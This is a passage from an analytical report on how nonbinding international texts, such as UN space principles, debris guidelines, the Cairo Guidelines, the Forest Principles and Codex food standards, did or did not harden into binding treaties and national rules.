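The space committee produced four more treaties between 1967 and 1979. Three of them, on the rescue of astronauts, liability and the registration of spacecraft, developed principles from the 1963 declaration in more detail. The fourth, the Moon Agreement of 1979, called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its parties to set up an international regime for exploiting them once this became feasible. It entered into force in 1984 after five ratifications, but fewer than twenty states have joined. The United States, Russia and China are not among them, and no party has landed a spacecraft on the Moon by itself.

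After 1979 the committee stopped producing treaties. Its next text concerned satellites that broadcast television directly to homes in other countries. The General Assembly had begun this work in 1972 with a resolution that mentioned the importance of concluding "an international agreement or agreements". In 1982 it adopted nonbinding principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan voted against them.

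Many governments wanted the right to refuse foreign broadcasts, while Western governments defended the free flow of information. Under the principles, a state that plans a service must notify the receiving states, consult them if they ask, and broadcast only under agreements or arrangements. Western opponents saw this as giving receiving states a veto. For signals that unavoidably spill over a border, the principles leave the rules entirely to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that manages radio frequencies and whose regulations already bind its members.

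The principles on remote sensing, the observation of the Earth's surface from space, passed without a vote in 1986. Lee and Freeland report that a significant number of states had wanted operators to obtain a country's consent before photographing it. Principle XII instead gives the observed state access to the data on its own territory, without discrimination and at reasonable cost. Many states were unhappy with that compromise, and Lee and Freeland conclude that it did not become customary international law.

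Their classification of the other principles calls for caution. They infer custom mainly from the lack of controversy in the negotiations, and they call their reading of the record on the broadcasting principles "cursory". They also contradict themselves on sharing data about natural disasters, which they treat as widely accepted in the discussion but list as "not custom" in the table.

One part of the remote sensing text did become binding, but only on private operators with an American licence. A 1992 US law requires them to offer foreign governments unenhanced data about those governments' own territory on reasonable terms, which closely follows Principle XII. A regulator can therefore enforce a rule that governments would probably never have agreed to in a treaty.

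The UN's principles on nuclear power sources in space followed an accident in January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed compensation, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars without admitting liability. The UN did not adopt the principles until December 1992, again without a vote. They cover only reactors and similar devices that generate electricity on board, not nuclear propulsion, and according to the preamble they will need revision as the technology changes. The safety framework that the committee wrote with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2009 was also nonbinding. Unlike the Chernobyl explosion eight years later, the Cosmos accident therefore led to nonbinding principles but no treaty. Only a few countries flew reactors, and the liability treaty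 already gave victims a way to claim compensation.

One explanation for why treaty-making stopped is that the committee's membership grew larger and more varied. It had 28 members while it negotiated the first treaties and began to admit many more developing countries in 1974. Van Eijk accepts that most of the binding texts came before this expansion, but argues that the committee moved faster then because states that might have objected were excluded. The committee also decides by consensus, so the leading space powers can block any new treaty.

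Clearer commercial interests are at least as important. In 1963 nobody had put a satellite into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. By 1982 broadcasters were preparing commercial services, and governments could tell who would profit from each rule. The Moon Agreement failed over a similar question, because the countries able to mine the Moon did not want to share the proceeds. Treaty-making has not recovered, and the Belfer Center (2025) considers new space treaties politically unrealistic because of competing national interests. It also finds that attempts to develop customary law have produced no coherent set of binding norms.

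### Debris rules in national licences

Old satellites, rocket stages and fragments travel fast enough to destroy a working spacecraft. In 2002 the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a forum of the main space agencies, issued guidelines for limiting this debris. Under the guidelines, operators in low Earth orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, should remove a spacecraft within 25 years of its mission ending, usually by lowering it until the atmosphere drags it down. Operators in geostationary orbit should move a retired satellite to a higher "graveyard" orbit.

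The UN space committee adopted a shorter version in 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. The UN guidelines are explicitly not legally binding and omit the 25-year figure. China had destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test in January 2007, creating thousands of trackable fragments. The test drew attention to debris, but negotiators had largely finished the text by then.

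National regulators made the guidelines binding. Under the Outer Space Treaty, governments must authorise and supervise private operators, so most already had some form of licensing and could add conditions to it. France put the 25-year limit into its 2011 regulations under a 2008 space law, and the government can suspend or withdraw an operator's authorisation for breaking the rules. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, has required applicants to disclose their disposal plans since 2004 and used the 25-year limit as its benchmark.

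In September 2022 the FCC replaced the 25-year benchmark for disposing of satellites with a firm limit of five years. It applied to satellites launched after 29 September 2024, including foreign satellites whose operators want to serve American customers. The duty to dispose of satellites comes from the international guidelines, but the FCC chose the five-year figure itself because it no longer considered 25 years adequate, with thousands of new satellites on the way. The requirement became stricter as it hardened into a binding rule, contrary to the expectation that a text demands less once it becomes binding. The FCC did not have to negotiate the figure with foreign governments.

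The FCC imposed its first debris fine in October 2023. DISH Network, a television company, had promised in 2012 to raise its satellite EchoStar-7 to 300 kilometres above geostationary orbit at the end of its life. The satellite ran short of fuel, and DISH left it only about 122 kilometres above that orbit. The company admitted liability, paid $150,000 and agreed to a compliance plan. The fine enforced a promise in the satellite's licence; the five-year rule did not apply because the satellite was geostationary. The fine was small for a company of that size, but a violation could also make it harder for an operator to get the further licences it needs.

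The European Commission proposed similar rules for the whole EU in June 2025. Its draft EU Space Act would apply from 2030 and would also cover foreign operators that provide services in the EU. The draft still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments, so it creates no duties and does not yet count toward hardening.

Compliance figures are only limited evidence of whether licence rules raised compliance. NASA's inspector general reported in 2021 that worldwide compliance with the 25-year guideline had averaged 20 to 30 percent over the previous decade. The European Space Agency's 2025 report on the space environment found that about 90 percent of rocket stages in low orbit now met the 25-year standard and about 80 percent met a five-year one. The two sets of figures can't be used as a before-and-after comparison because the later ones count only rocket stages.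 France and the United States also already had licence rules during the decade of low compliance, although many of the spacecraft retiring then were launched before those rules took effect.

The FCC's five-year rule cannot explain the improvement, because even a satellite that launched the day after the rule took effect and failed at once would have until September 2029 to leave orbit. Many operators have also moved to lower altitudes for commercial reasons. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which make up most working satellites, mainly fly at around 550 kilometres or lower, where a dead satellite usually falls out of orbit within about five years. The figures are more consistent with the loss-avoidance theory, in which rules become binding once most of those affected can easily comply.

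### Dates, holdouts and outcomes

| Nonbinding text | Binding rule | Years between them | Main holdouts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Legal Principles (1963) | Outer Space Treaty, in force 1967 | 3.8 | None among the major space powers | Partial |
| Broadcasting principles (1982) | None | – | The United States and 12 other states voted against | None |
| Remote sensing principles (1986) | US licence condition on data access, 1992 | About 6 | Operators without a US licence | Partial for data access, none for the rest |
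| Nuclear power principles (1992) | None | – | No state voted against | None |
| Debris guidelines (2002 and 2007) | French regulations, 2011; FCC five-year rule, adopted 2022 | 9 and 20 from the 2002 text | Operators outside these licensing systems, and government satellites | Partial |

The 1963 declaration and the debris guidelines both rate as "partial", for opposite reasons. The Outer Space Treaty binds every major space power, but no body can penalise a state that breaks it. The FCC can fine an operator or refuse it a licence, but it has no power over a Chinese or Russian satellite that never serves the American market. The treaty entered into force 17 months after Johnson proposed it, but its rules became enforceable against private operators only where governments legislated. Each licensing rule was enforceable from the day it applied.

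## Environment: hazardous waste, traded chemicals, forests and ocean fertilisation

Environmental treaties allow closer comparisons than space law, because many of the same governments dealt with several problems within a few years. From the mid-1980s to 2008 they adopted nonbinding texts on hazardous waste, traded chemicals, forests and ocean fertilisation. The rules on waste and chemicals became treaty law. Governments never agreed to negotiate a global forest treaty, and a 2013 treaty amendment on ocean fertilisation still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect.

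### Hazardous waste and the Basel Convention

In the late 1980s, disposing of a ton of hazardous waste cost $100 to $2,000 in an industrialised country and $2.50 to $50 in Africa. *Regulating Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (Krueger, 1996) reports these prices and estimates that 10 to 20 percent of traded hazardous waste went from rich countries to poor ones. The receiving countries often lacked the equipment and trained officials to handle it safely.

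The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) treated its guidelines on toxic waste and the later treaty as parts of one plan. In 1981 a group of senior government experts advised UNEP to write guidelines that could lead to a global convention. A working group completed the Cairo Guidelines in 1985, and UNEP's Governing Council approved them on 17 June 1987. A 1989 United Nations report shows that the council authorised the treaty talks in the same decision.

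The guidelines included prior informed consent, which became the treaty's central rule. Under this rule, waste may leave a country only after the importing state and any state it passes through have received details of the shipment and agreed to it.

The United Nations' *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2011) attributes the start of talks on the convention to public outrage over waste exports. But the best-known scandals broke in 1988, when the talks were already under way. Early that year the crew of the Khian Sea, which had left Philadelphia carrying incinerator ash in 1986, dumped thousands of tons of it on a beach in Haiti. In June the Nigerian government discovered drums of toxic Italian waste in a yard in the port of Koko. Several European countries then turned away the Karin B, a ship carrying the waste back to Europe.

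These scandals brought more governments into the talks and increased pressure for strict rules. Attendance grew from 24 states at the first meeting in October 1987 to almost 80 at the last. Greenpeace gave developing countries information about hazardous waste, and in return several African governments briefed Greenpeace on the closed sessions.

Developing countries wanted a complete ban on the trade, while industrialised countries wanted exporters to notify the importing country without having to wait for an answer. Prior informed consent was a compromise, and it was already familiar to the main exporters. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had recommended it in 1986, and the European Community had put it in a directive the same year. Because the rule already existed elsewhere, the treaty might well have contained it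 even without the Cairo Guidelines.

The Basel Convention nearly failed at the final conference in March 1989. Representatives of 105 states signed the Final Act, which only recorded the proceedings, but just 35 states signed the convention itself. Every African state except Nigeria declined to sign because the treaty allowed the hazardous waste trade to continue. The United States, Britain and West Germany also declined, because they found it too restrictive. The convention entered into force in May 1992, and by 1996 the United States was the only significant country outside it. The US Senate had approved ratification in 1992, but Congress never passed the laws needed to implement the treaty.

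The convention still affects American exporters, because its parties may not trade hazardous waste with a non-party unless the two have a separate agreement with equally strict environmental standards. An American company therefore can't legally ship such waste to most developing countries, whose governments would violate the convention by accepting it.

The parties set up a compliance committee in 2002, but it can only advise or caution governments. National courts impose the penalties, since the convention requires governments to treat illegal waste traffic as a crime. In 2010 a Dutch court fined the oil trader Trafigura €1 million for illegally exporting waste that a contractor had dumped around Abidjan, in Ivory Coast, in 2006. The fine came too late to protect anyone in Abidjan, but it shows that a company can be penalised under the national laws that implement the convention.

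There is little evidence on whether the consent procedure changed the trade in its first years. Krueger found that proposals to send waste to countries outside the OECD were increasing and that governments were rejecting a smaller share of them. Exporters may have learned to propose only safer shipments, or officials in poor countries may have been approving forms they could not check. The secretariat could not tell which, because notifications and replies went directly between governments.

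### The ban on exports to poorer countries

After Basel, developing countries pursued a ban in other negotiations. In December 1989 the European Community agreed in Lomé IV, a trade and aid treaty, to stop exporting hazardous waste to its African, Caribbean and Pacific partners. In 1991 African governments adopted the Bamako Convention, which bans imports of hazardous waste into the continent. In March 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention decided that OECD countries should stop exporting hazardous waste to all other countries. The ban applied immediately to waste for final disposal and from the end of 1997 to waste for recycling.

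The 1994 decision did not change the text of the convention, and opponents argued that it did not bind them. In September 1995 the parties adopted the ban again, this time as an amendment that states would have to ratify.

The strongest resistance concerned recycling. The OECD valued the trade in recoverable waste at $16 billion in 1989, and some developing countries wanted the material. Krueger reported a year after the vote that India and Brazil were worried about the economic cost. Industry called the ban inefficient and patronising. Canada and Australia said their support would depend on a technical group's list of the wastes the ban would cover.

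The parties adopted detailed lists in 1998, but neither Canada nor Australia had ratified the amendment when it entered into force 21 years later. Abbott and Snidal's theory, in which governments accept binding law as uncertainty falls, would have predicted some movement toward ratification once the lists were ready. The two governments' economic interest in the trade explains their position better than the earlier lack of lists does.

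A dispute over how to count the parties added to the delay. The amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties, but the convention did not make clear whether this meant the parties in 1995 or the much larger later membership. In 2011 the parties chose the 1995 membership. Croatia's ratification in September 2019 met the threshold, and the amendment entered into force on 5 December 2019.

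The European Union put the ban into its own law from January 1998, so European exporters had an enforceable duty almost 22 years before the amendment took effect. Canada, Japan, Australia and the United States remained outside the ban when it took force. The EU could not extend the strict rule to the other large exporters that opposed it.

The parties controlled trade in plastic waste much faster. In May 2019 they agreed to require consent for most shipments of mixed or contaminated plastic, and the new rules applied from January 2021. They did this by amending the convention's annexes, and an annex amendment takes effect for every party that does not object in time. The export ban could take effect only after dozens of governments had ratified it.

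### How consent works for traded chemicals

A similar problem arose with pesticides and industrial chemicals that governments had banned at home but still allowed companies to export. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and UNEP adopted its London Guidelines on traded chemicals in 1987. Under both, an exporting government was originally supposed to tell the importing government about a ban, but did not have to wait for a reply.

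Campaigners and developing countries wanted a right of refusal. Krueger traces the idea to a 1977 UNEP decision and quotes American industry as calling such a system "inherently impractical, burdensome, and bureaucratic" in 1986. FAO and UNEP nevertheless added prior informed consent to both texts in 1989. UNEP and FAO's *Overview of the Prior Informed Consent and Information Exchange Procedures* (1995) describes how the voluntary version worked.

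1. **Notice of a ban.** A government that banned or severely restricted a chemical to protect health or the environment notified the two organisations. For bans after 1 January 1992, a single country's decision made the chemical eligible for the procedure. Older bans counted only if at least five countries had acted. Very toxic pesticides could also qualify if they were dangerous under working conditions in developing countries.
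2. **Decision guidance.** The organisations sent every participating government a document on the chemical's uses, health effects and environmental risks, the measures other countries had taken, and ways to reduce exposure.
3. **Import response.** Within 90 days, the importing government reported whether it would accept the chemical, refuse it or accept it under conditions. It could also give a provisional answer and ask for more time or help. A refusal had to cover imports from every country and any production at home, so governments could not use it merely to protect a domestic manufacturer.
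4. **Exporter's duty.** The organisations circulated all responses every six months. Exporting governments informed their companies and took what steps their laws allowed to prevent unwanted shipments. If an importing government had not replied, exports could continue only if it had registered or requested the chemical or had received it before.

This procedure, unlike a ban, let each country decide whether to import a chemical, and it did not recommend either choice. DDT was one of the first pesticides it covered. A country with a serious malaria problem could study the guidance and keep importing DDT to kill mosquitoes, while its neighbour refused all shipments.

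By December 1995, 144 countries had joined and the procedure covered 17 chemicals or groups of chemicals. But to join, a government only had to name an office to handle the paperwork. FAO and UNEP also asked each country for a full list of its own bans, but by January 1996 they had only 28 countries' lists to circulate.

Victor's *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997) calls the shortage of relevant data a major failing of the voluntary system, because without it nobody could firmly judge whether the system worked. He warned that the negotiators of the binding version were about to repeat the mistake. He also acknowledged that nobody could know what would have happened if consent had been a legal duty from the start.

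Officials could correct the procedure's design while it was voluntary. In 1994, for example, its expert group concluded that a guidance document about one pesticide formulation was of little practical use to developing countries. Without needing any government to ratify the change, the group switched to documents on the active ingredient that also identified the formulations causing concern.

### What changed when consent became a legal duty

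The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio called for a binding version by 2000. According to the Rotterdam Convention secretariat, negotiators met from March 1996 to March 1998 and finished two years before the deadline. Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998, which kept the same four steps but changed several rules.

| | Voluntary procedure | Rotterdam Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Bans needed to propose a chemical | One country (five for bans before 1992) | Two countries, in different regions |
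| Who adds it to the list | FAO and UNEP, on expert advice | All parties, by consensus |
| Time for an import response | 90 days | Nine months |
| If the importing country does not reply | No new exports, with exceptions | The same, but for one year only |
| Exporting country's duty | Take appropriate steps within its powers | Legal duty to make exporters obey import decisions |

Raustiala expects negotiators to weaken a text's demands when they make it binding, and most of these changes fit his prediction. The consensus rule has had the largest effect, because it gives every party a veto over new listings. The convention's scientific committee recommended listing chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, in time for the parties' 2006 meeting. A few governments, mainly from countries that produce or use it, have blocked the listing at successive meetings. Under the voluntary procedure,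 FAO and UNEP had already listed another form of asbestos without needing unanimous approval. But the convention strengthened the exporter's duty, which was the main purpose of making consent binding.

Governments began applying most of the new rules voluntarily before the convention entered into force in February 2004. UNEP and FAO counted 165 participants in October 2001, and the number later passed 170. Krueger's *Information in International Environmental Governance* (2000) found that the new procedure had made information exchange clearer and more transparent. The convention was not yet binding in 2000, so the improvement probably came from better design rather than legal force.

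Industrialised countries could easily accept the legal duty. Several already required companies by law to give notice before exporting banned chemicals, and by 1995 the leading industry associations supported the voluntary procedure. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, describes the convention's basic purpose as moving responsibility for controlling the trade from importing to exporting countries. The convention did not require exporters to stop making any chemical. This supports Guzman and Meyer's prediction that states make a rule binding once most of them can easily comply with it.

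The United States signed the convention in September 1998 but has not ratified it. The parties created a compliance committee in 2019, but it can do little more than advise, issue a statement of concern or publicise a violation. Penalties again come from national law. The EU's version is stricter and requires explicit consent for many chemicals the convention doesn't list.

Violations still occur. Boston University's *The Effectiveness of Global Chemicals Treaties* describes a study that documented both legal and illegal exports of listed chemicals. Nobody has comparable figures for the 1990s, so no one can tell whether the legal duty reduced the illegal trade.

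### Why governments never agreed on a forest treaty

In July 1990, the G7 proposed a global forest convention at its Houston summit. Most developing countries opposed this when preparations for the Rio summit began the following month. In March 1991, the preparatory committee agreed that Rio would produce only a nonbinding statement. India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention* reports that many developing countries distrusted even this, fearing that industrialised countries would use it against them as soft law.

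Governments therefore ruled out a treaty more than a year before they adopted the Forest Principles in June 1992. By contrast, UNEP's council approved the Cairo Guidelines together with a mandate for treaty talks. The Forest Principles fit Kirton and Trebilcock's description of soft law as a substitute that states create when they can't agree on a treaty.

Industrialised countries treated forests as a global environmental concern, while developing countries saw them mainly as a national resource. Malaysia and India led the opposition to a forest convention. Malaysia was a major exporter of tropical timber, and a treaty could have restricted how it used its own land. Humphreys (1994) shows that tropical countries offered to conserve some forest in return for money and technology. The two sides never agreed on how much money and technology that would require.

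Industrialised countries had paid to solve a similar problem under the ozone treaties, through a fund that covered developing countries' costs. This approach was harder to apply to forests. Factories could switch to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, but a country that stops clearing forest gives up farmland and timber sales year after year, so the payments would have to continue for as long as the forest stood.

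Some countries later changed sides on a forest convention, but the outcome stayed the same. At a UN special session in June 1997, India still opposed a convention, and its environment minister told delegates, "We do not need a forest convention." India Environment Portal's *High drama* reports that the United States was no longer keen on a binding treaty, while Malaysia and Indonesia now wanted one. Timber exporters were facing boycotts and private certification schemes in Europe, and Malaysia and Indonesia may have hoped that a treaty would replace these with a single standard.

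Malaysia's change of position shows that an early opponent can become a supporter when its commercial interests change. But in 1997, still too few of the large forest and timber powers favoured a treaty.

In 2000 governments created the UN Forum on Forests and asked it to consider, within five years, a mandate for a legal framework. Its members could not agree on one. In 2007 they adopted another voluntary text, the Non-Legally Binding Instrument on All Types of Forests, which sets four global objectives, including ending the loss of forest cover. In 2015 they renamed it the United Nations Forest Instrument and left its legal status unchanged.

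Importing countries have made some binding timber rules of their own. From 2013, an EU regulation barred companies from putting illegally harvested timber on the European market, with penalties under national law. These rules don't count as turning the Forest Principles into binding law, because their content comes from elsewhere. The regulation defined illegal harvesting by the laws of the country where the timber grew, and the principles discourage unilateral restrictions on the timber trade.

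### Ocean fertilisation and the missing ratifications

Plankton in some parts of the ocean grow slowly because the water contains little iron. Adding iron makes them multiply and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of this carbon sinks when they die. Scientists disagree about how much of it stays in the deep ocean and for how long. They also worry about damage to marine food webs and loss of oxygen in deeper water.

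In 2007 an American company, Planktos, announced that it would spread iron in the sea near the Galápagos Islands, hoping to sell carbon credits from the work. It never spread the iron, but the plan drew the attention of governments that belong to two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the stricter London Protocol of 1996. In October 2008 they jointly resolved that ocean fertilisation should not go ahead except as legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which experiments qualify, according to *Marine geoengineering* by the IMO, the UN shipping agency that provides the treaties' secretariat.

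The resolution was nonbinding but closely tied to the two binding treaties. It asked governments to treat other fertilisation projects as contrary to the treaties' aims and not to exempt them from the definition of dumping. Governments are free to reject this reading, but one that follows it can use its existing dumping laws against a company, which gives the resolution some legal weight through the reference route.

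In July 2012 a company working with a Haida village in western Canada put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific, hoping to increase salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The project increased the pressure for a legal ban, but the parties to the London Protocol had already promised in the 2008 resolution to consider a binding rule. In October 2013 they adopted an amendment that regulates marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the sea to counter climate change. Ocean fertilisation is the only technique it covers so far. Governments may permit it only for research that has passed an environmental assessment.

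Two-thirds of the protocol's parties, or 37 of about 55, must accept the amendment. OSPAR (2026), the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, reports that nine states have done so, including Britain, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. At the average pace since 2013, the remaining 28 acceptances would take about 40 years. Every state that joins the protocol without accepting the amendment may also raise the number required, the same difficulty that held back the Basel export ban until 2011.

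Governments disagreed less deeply about this rule than about forests, since the protocol's parties were able to adopt it. The more likely obstacle is that ratification takes parliamentary time and brings little immediate benefit, since few companies have tried to fertilise the ocean and the 2008 resolution already gives governments an agreed position. At their 2023 meeting the parties again called for deferring all marine geoengineering except legitimate research, and in 2025 they drew up a plan to increase ratifications, according to an IMO statement.

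Two other changes to the London Protocol show how much the amendment procedure matters. In November 2006 the parties allowed the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed by changing an annex, and the change took effect 100 days later without any ratifications. In 2009 they agreed to let countries export carbon dioxide for such storage, but this meant amending an article, which requires acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. That amendment has not entered into force either. In 2019, once several countries had storage projects to pursue, the parties agreed that those wanting to export carbon dioxide could apply the amendment provisionally.

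No comparable group of governments or companies urgently needs the 2013 amendment. That could change if more companies sell ocean-based carbon credits. The industry's growth would give governments a stronger reason to ratify, but it would also give more companies a reason to lobby against strict rules. The United States has joined the 1972 convention but not the protocol, so the amendment would not bind it even after entering into force.

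### Dates, holdouts and outcomes

| Nonbinding text | Binding rule | Years from text to law in force | Main holdouts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo Guidelines (1987) | Basel Convention, in force 1992 | 4.9 | United States | Partial |
| Decision against exports to non-OECD countries (1994) | EU law, 1998; Basel amendment, in force 2019 | 3.8 in the EU; 25.7 by treaty | United States, Canada, Japan and Australia | Partial |
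| Consent procedure for chemicals (1989) | Rotterdam Convention, in force 2004 | About 15 | United States | Partial |
| Forest Principles (1992) and forest instrument (2007) | None | – | India throughout the 1990s; Malaysia at first, the United States later | None |
| Ocean fertilisation resolution (2008) | London Protocol amendment, adopted 2013 but not in force | – | Most of the protocol's parties; the United States is not a party | None by treaty |

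The negotiations took little of this time. Delegates wrote the Basel Convention in 17 months and the Rotterdam Convention in two years, which Victor found typical for environmental treaties. Most of the delay came before governments agreed to negotiate or after they adopted the text. The Basel Convention took three years to enter into force after adoption, the Rotterdam Convention more than five, and the export ban 24.

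## Biotechnology: modified organisms, food standards and human cloning

Scientists wrote the first nonbinding text on genetic engineering, whereas governments wrote the first ones on hazardous waste and forests. A US funding agency soon made the scientists' text a condition of research grants. Later, a treaty covered trade in modified organisms, and trade law gave legal weight to voluntary food standards. A UN attempt to ban human cloning by treaty ended in a declaration that 34 states voted against.

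### Asilomar and the American research guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that they might accidentally create dangerous microbes, and in 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes the participants as mostly American scientists, with some company and government representatives and 16 journalists. They issued nonbinding recommendations to match the safety precautions to each experiment's estimated risk.

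The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, based its June 1976 guidelines on these recommendations. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment. The NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, although the guidelines were not law. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental recombinant DNA treatment without the required approval. The NIH withdrew some of his funding.

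Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to cover them in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied the guidelines to every laboratory in the city.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) cites the history of the first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Scientists did write the rules, but a laboratory that ignored them risked its income, so the case provides little evidence about whether scientists would have complied without that threat.

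The guidelines were also easier to change than a statute or treaty, though the NIH still took two and a half years to make its first major revision. It then relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s as the feared accidents did not happen. The American limit on orbital debris, by contrast, became stricter once regulators learned more.

### The road to the Cartagena Protocol

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to use modified organisms outside the laboratory. In 1986 the OECD published safety considerations that advised regulators to assess each organism separately and to move in stages from the laboratory to the field. Its experts saw no scientific basis for special legislation on recombinant DNA. The European Community rejected that conclusion but adopted the OECD's method, and in 1990 it legally required a case-by-case assessment before anyone could release a modified organism.

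The global treaty grew out of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which required its parties to consider a protocol on the safe transfer of modified organisms. On 17 November 1995 they agreed to negotiate one and aimed to finish in 1998. UNEP's technical guidelines on safety in biotechnology followed in December, mainly to help governments until the protocol was ready.

The guidelines therefore can't have caused the negotiating mandate. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* only takes note of them, and the protocol's preamble doesn't mention them. The protocol does require case-by-case risk assessment, but negotiators could have taken that from the OECD or European law.

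The protocol draws more clearly on the nonbinding Rio Declaration of 1992. Under Principle 15, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious environmental harm. The protocol cites this principle in its preamble and first article, and turns it into a right to refuse an import when the science is uncertain.

### How advance informed agreement works

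The protocol's main procedure, advance informed agreement, resembles the prior informed consent that governs hazardous waste and listed chemicals. But it applies only before the first shipment of a modified organism that the importing country will release into the environment, such as seed for planting.

1. **Notification.** The exporting government notifies the importing government in writing, or makes the exporter do so. National law must require the exporter's information to be accurate.
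2. **Acknowledgement.** Within 90 days, the importing government confirms receipt. It also states whether it will follow its own national rules, which must be consistent with the protocol, or the protocol's procedure.
3. **Risk assessment.** The importing government ensures that someone assesses the risks. It may require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it.
4. **Decision.** Within 270 days of receiving the notification, the importing government approves the shipment, prohibits it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions.
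5. **Review.** The importing government can change its decision when new scientific information appears. The exporter can also ask for a review, and must receive an answer within 90 days.

Silence never counts as consent, so a poor country with few trained officials does not lose its right to refuse by missing a deadline.

Under the Cartagena Protocol, a government may refuse to import a modified organism whose effects are uncertain, but it must base the decision on a scientifically sound risk assessment. LegaCarta's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity* is therefore only partly right in saying that countries can ban imports even without scientific evidence of harm.

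### Exporters and importers

The protocol nearly failed because of a dispute over grain exports. The main exporters, the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay, negotiated as the Miami Group. They feared that consent procedures would delay bulk shipments in which modified and ordinary crops were mixed. Most developing countries wanted consent to be required for every modified organism, and the European Union wanted a clear right to act on precaution. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, and governments held three rounds of informal talks before adopting the protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

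The exporters won an exemption from the strictest procedure for organisms that people will eat, feed to animals or process. A government that approves such a crop at home only has to post the details in a shared database within 15 days, and each importing country then applies its own law. Grain for food and feed makes up most of the trade, so the strictest procedure covers only a small part of it. This fits Raustiala's view that states weaken an agreement's demands in return for making it legally binding.

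Negotiators did not settle whether WTO rules would prevail over the protocol, as exporters wanted, or whether the two would have equal rank, as the European Union wanted. The preamble accommodates both positions. It states in consecutive clauses that the protocol does not change any rights under existing agreements and that this does not make the protocol subordinate to them.

The protocol entered into force in September 2003 and now has more than 170 parties. The United States can't join because it has never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, and only parties to that convention may join. Among the other major exporters, Canada and Argentina signed the protocol without ratifying it and Australia never signed, but Brazil, the second-largest grower of modified crops, joined in 2003.

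The protocol defines an "export" as a shipment from one party to another. The United States is not a party, so advance informed agreement does not formally apply to American seed, although parties must keep their trade with non-parties consistent with the protocol's objective. In practice, an American company still has to obey the importing country's law. The Basel Convention puts more pressure on countries to join because it restricts trade with non-parties.

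The protocol's compliance committee can advise or caution a government but cannot fine anyone. *Genetically Modified Microorganisms*, a review of these organisms' risks and regulation, points out that each country has to implement and enforce the protocol through its own laws. A country without such laws has formal consent rights but little means of stopping a shipment.

Governments accepted these rules while scientists and regulators still disagreed about the risks of modified crops. This is evidence against the prediction that states wait for the main facts to be settled. However, the protocol gave importers a right and placed most of the costs on exporters, several of which did not join. Uncertainty may be less of an obstacle when most parties expect to benefit whatever the facts turn out to be.

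### How trade law gave weight to voluntary food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) created in 1963, sets standards for food safety and quality. By 1993 it had established 3,019 maximum limits for pesticide residues, which governments were free to ignore.

This changed on 1 January 1995, when the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect. The agreement lets countries choose their own level of protection but, as the WTO explains, requires them to base their rules on science. It names Codex as the source of international standards for food safety. Codex standards remained voluntary, so this is an example of the reference route. The legal consequences depend on how closely a national rule follows the standard.

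| National rule | Position under WTO law |
|---|---|
| Conforms to the Codex standard | Presumed lawful, though another country may try to prove otherwise |
| Based on the standard but different in some respects | Permitted, but without the presumption |
| Stricter than the standard | Lawful only with scientific justification, including a risk assessment |

The dispute over hormones in beef tested this arrangement. American and Canadian farmers give cattle growth hormones, and since 1989 the European Community had banned imports of meat from treated animals. In July 1995 the United States and its allies persuaded Codex to adopt residue limits for the hormones by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. Under these limits, the meat counted as safe to sell. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996.

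A WTO panel ruled in August 1997 that national rules "based on" Codex standards had to conform to them. The Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from panels, rejected this reading in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). It reasoned that the panel's reading would have turned voluntary standards into binding ones, and it would not lightly assume that sovereign states had agreed to that. The European Community could therefore have kept its stricter rules if it had an adequate risk assessment to support them, but it lost because it did not have one.

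The duty to assess risks decided the case. The Codex limits strengthened the complaint, but the exporters could probably have won without them. Even though Codex had adopted no standard for the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, the European Community lost on it too, for the same lack of a risk assessment.

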